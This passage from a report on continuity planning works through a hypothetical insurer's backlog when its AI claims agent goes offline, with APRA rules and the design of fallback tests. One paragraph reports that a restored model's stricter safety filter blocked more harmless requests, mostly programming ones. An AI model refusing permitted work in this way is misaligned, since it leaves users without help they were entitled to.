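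Businesses could switch to a different model, because the order named only two. Switching was fairly easy in June, since companies had used Fable 5 for only three days and had probably used another model the week before. An insurer whose agent had run on the same model for two years would find it harder. None of these accounts mentions an insurer, and few insurers are likely to have relied on a three-day-old model to manage claims.

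Contract terms would have done little to prevent the interruption. CPS 230 requires contracts to state which duties continue during events beyond the parties' control, but APRA says this clause is meant to provide clarity, not guarantee service. DORA's transition period is similarly limited because a supplier can't lawfully promise to ignore a government order.

When Anthropic restored the model, it started with its own services and gave no date for the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so customers who rented it there had to wait longer. Anthropic also added a stricter safety filter that blocked more harmless requests, mostly in programming, and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. An insurer would have needed to rerun its prepared test claims before letting the changed model decide real ones.

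### A week without the claims agent

Suppose the developer withdraws the model behind the hypothetical insurer's agent on a Monday morning. Claims keep arriving at 10,000 a day. The insurer has 17 handlers who normally review escalated cases, and it recalls 83 former handlers from other departments. The same number of handlers work each day, including weekends, and each has six productive hours.

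A practised handler takes 20 minutes to decide a claim from scratch, so she can decide 18 a day. The recalled staff haven't decided a claim for two years and need 30 minutes per claim, so each can decide 12 a day. Together the team decides 1,302 claims a day, 13% of those that arrive.

| Fallback | Claims decided in the first week | Backlog after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 17 current handlers only | 2,142 | 67,858 |
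| With 83 recalled staff, out of practice | 9,114 | 60,886 |
| With 83 recalled staff, still in practice | 12,600 | 57,400 |
| Out-of-practice staff, plus fixed rules for 3,000 simple claims a day | 30,114 | 39,886 |
| Out-of-practice staff, plus a second model from Wednesday | 57,584 | 12,416 |

If the outage lasted 18 days and the insurer had only the 100 handlers, the backlog would reach about 157,000. Keeping up by hand would take 556 handlers every day. No insurer will pay that many people to wait for an outage, since saving their wages was a reason to automate. Manual work can therefore protect some customers, but it can't replace the agent at this volume.

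In the table, the second model makes the largest difference, assuming it works. The insurer would need to have already tested it on the prepared claims, with the same instructions and tools, because there would be no time to test it properly between Monday and Wednesday. Fixed rules make a smaller difference but don't depend on any model supplier. Under these rules, the customer would have to type the date, cause and amount into a form because no model could read her documents.

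With so few handlers, the insurer has to choose which claims to decide first. If 5% of claims are urgent, such as those from families who can't live in their homes, that is 500 a day, and the team can decide all of them and 802 others. But if the agent used to sort incoming claims, somebody else must now find the urgent ones, and reading each claim for one minute would take 167 hours a day and occupy 28 handlers. A question on the claim form, such as whether the customer has running water, would take much less staff time. Some people will exaggerate, so handlers should be able to move a claim back down the queue.

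The burst pipe customer might qualify because she has no working kitchen. If her claim still takes too long, the insurer could pay her €1,000 towards the repair and settle the rest later.

In this example, lost practice adds only 3,486 claims to the week's backlog. Losing the people is worse, because once fewer than 17 of the 83 former handlers remain at the company, the team can't keep up even with urgent claims. Out-of-practice handlers may also misread an exclusion, and nobody would be free to check their work. CPS 230 requires an insurer to maintain the people and skills its continuity plan needs, and the APRA guidance suggests considering which capabilities must stay in-house before choosing a supplier. The insurer should therefore count its former handlers when it first hands their work to the agent.

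Some claims will also be half finished when the model becomes unavailable. A handler who can't tell whether the agent had already sent a payment may send it again. The insurer needs its own record of every completed step, stored where it can read the record without relying on the vendor.

The disruption continues after the insurer reconnects the agent. If the agent can decide 15,000 claims a day, it needs about 12 days to clear the first week's backlog. During that period it will escalate 750 cases a day, at the usual rate of 5%, and reviewing them takes 25 people instead of 17. If the insurer releases all its recalled staff on the first day, the escalated cases will form a second queue.

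### APRA's 2027 stress test

A stress test assesses how firms would cope with an imagined crisis. Recamara (2026), in *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*, reports that APRA's 2027 test will model disruption caused by AI for the first time. He adds that 80 of its top 100 service providers are offshore. Location matters because a foreign government can interrupt a service that Australian customers rely on, as the Fable 5 suspension shows.

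According to GRC Report's *APRA Maps Out a Tougher Test for Financial Resilience*, APRA is paying closer attention to suppliers that banks, insurers and pension trustees share, and a new system-wide stress test will examine how disruption could spread between them. Mondaq's *Frontier AI* lists AI model providers among the common suppliers discussed at the regulators' industry meetings. APRA should be able to identify many shared suppliers from the registers firms must now send it each year, though these may omit a model developer that firms use only through another vendor.

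A joint test could reveal problems that no insurer would find alone. Ten insurers might each plan to hire temporary handlers from the same agency, or to switch to the same second model. Each plan could work in its own exercise but fail if all ten insurers had to use their plans on the same day.

UA.News does not name the firms that will take part, so it is unclear whether they include insurers. It reports that APRA's chair thinks disruptions are likely and is discussing with firms whether they can restore services quickly. If insurers take part, APRA should measure customers' waiting times as well as financial losses. An insurer with 60,000 undecided claims still holds the money it owes, so its cash position may look healthy while customers go without repairs.

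### What a credible fallback test would show

The insurer should decide beforehand what counts as passing, then switch the agent off, perhaps for all claims from one region for two days. A tabletop discussion can establish who is allowed to order a shutdown, but not whether former handlers still have working logins. Under the APRA guidance, a test report should cover the operations and tolerance levels tested, whether the firm met them, and who will fix any problems by when. The guidance also suggests testing jointly with the supplier, which would show whether the supplier can turn off the agent without the insurer losing access to the claim files.

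For the claims agent, a useful report would include these results:

- the time from the order to stop until the last payment or letter went out
- the number of half-finished claims, and how many the handlers could trace
- the share of urgent claims decided within the promised two days
- the handlers' error rate on prepared claims mixed into the queue
- the second model's results on the same prepared claims, and whether it shares a developer or cloud provider with the first
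- the backlog at the end, and the date on which the insurer expected to clear it

The two-day trial would cover only one region, so the insurer would have to calculate whether the same staff could handle claims from the whole country. If the region produces a tenth of the insurer's claims, 1,000 would arrive each day and the team of 100 could easily decide them all. The insurer would pass the trial but learn almost nothing about how it would cope with a national outage. A fair trial would use ten handlers, with the same mix of current and recalled staff, and let undecided claims build up.
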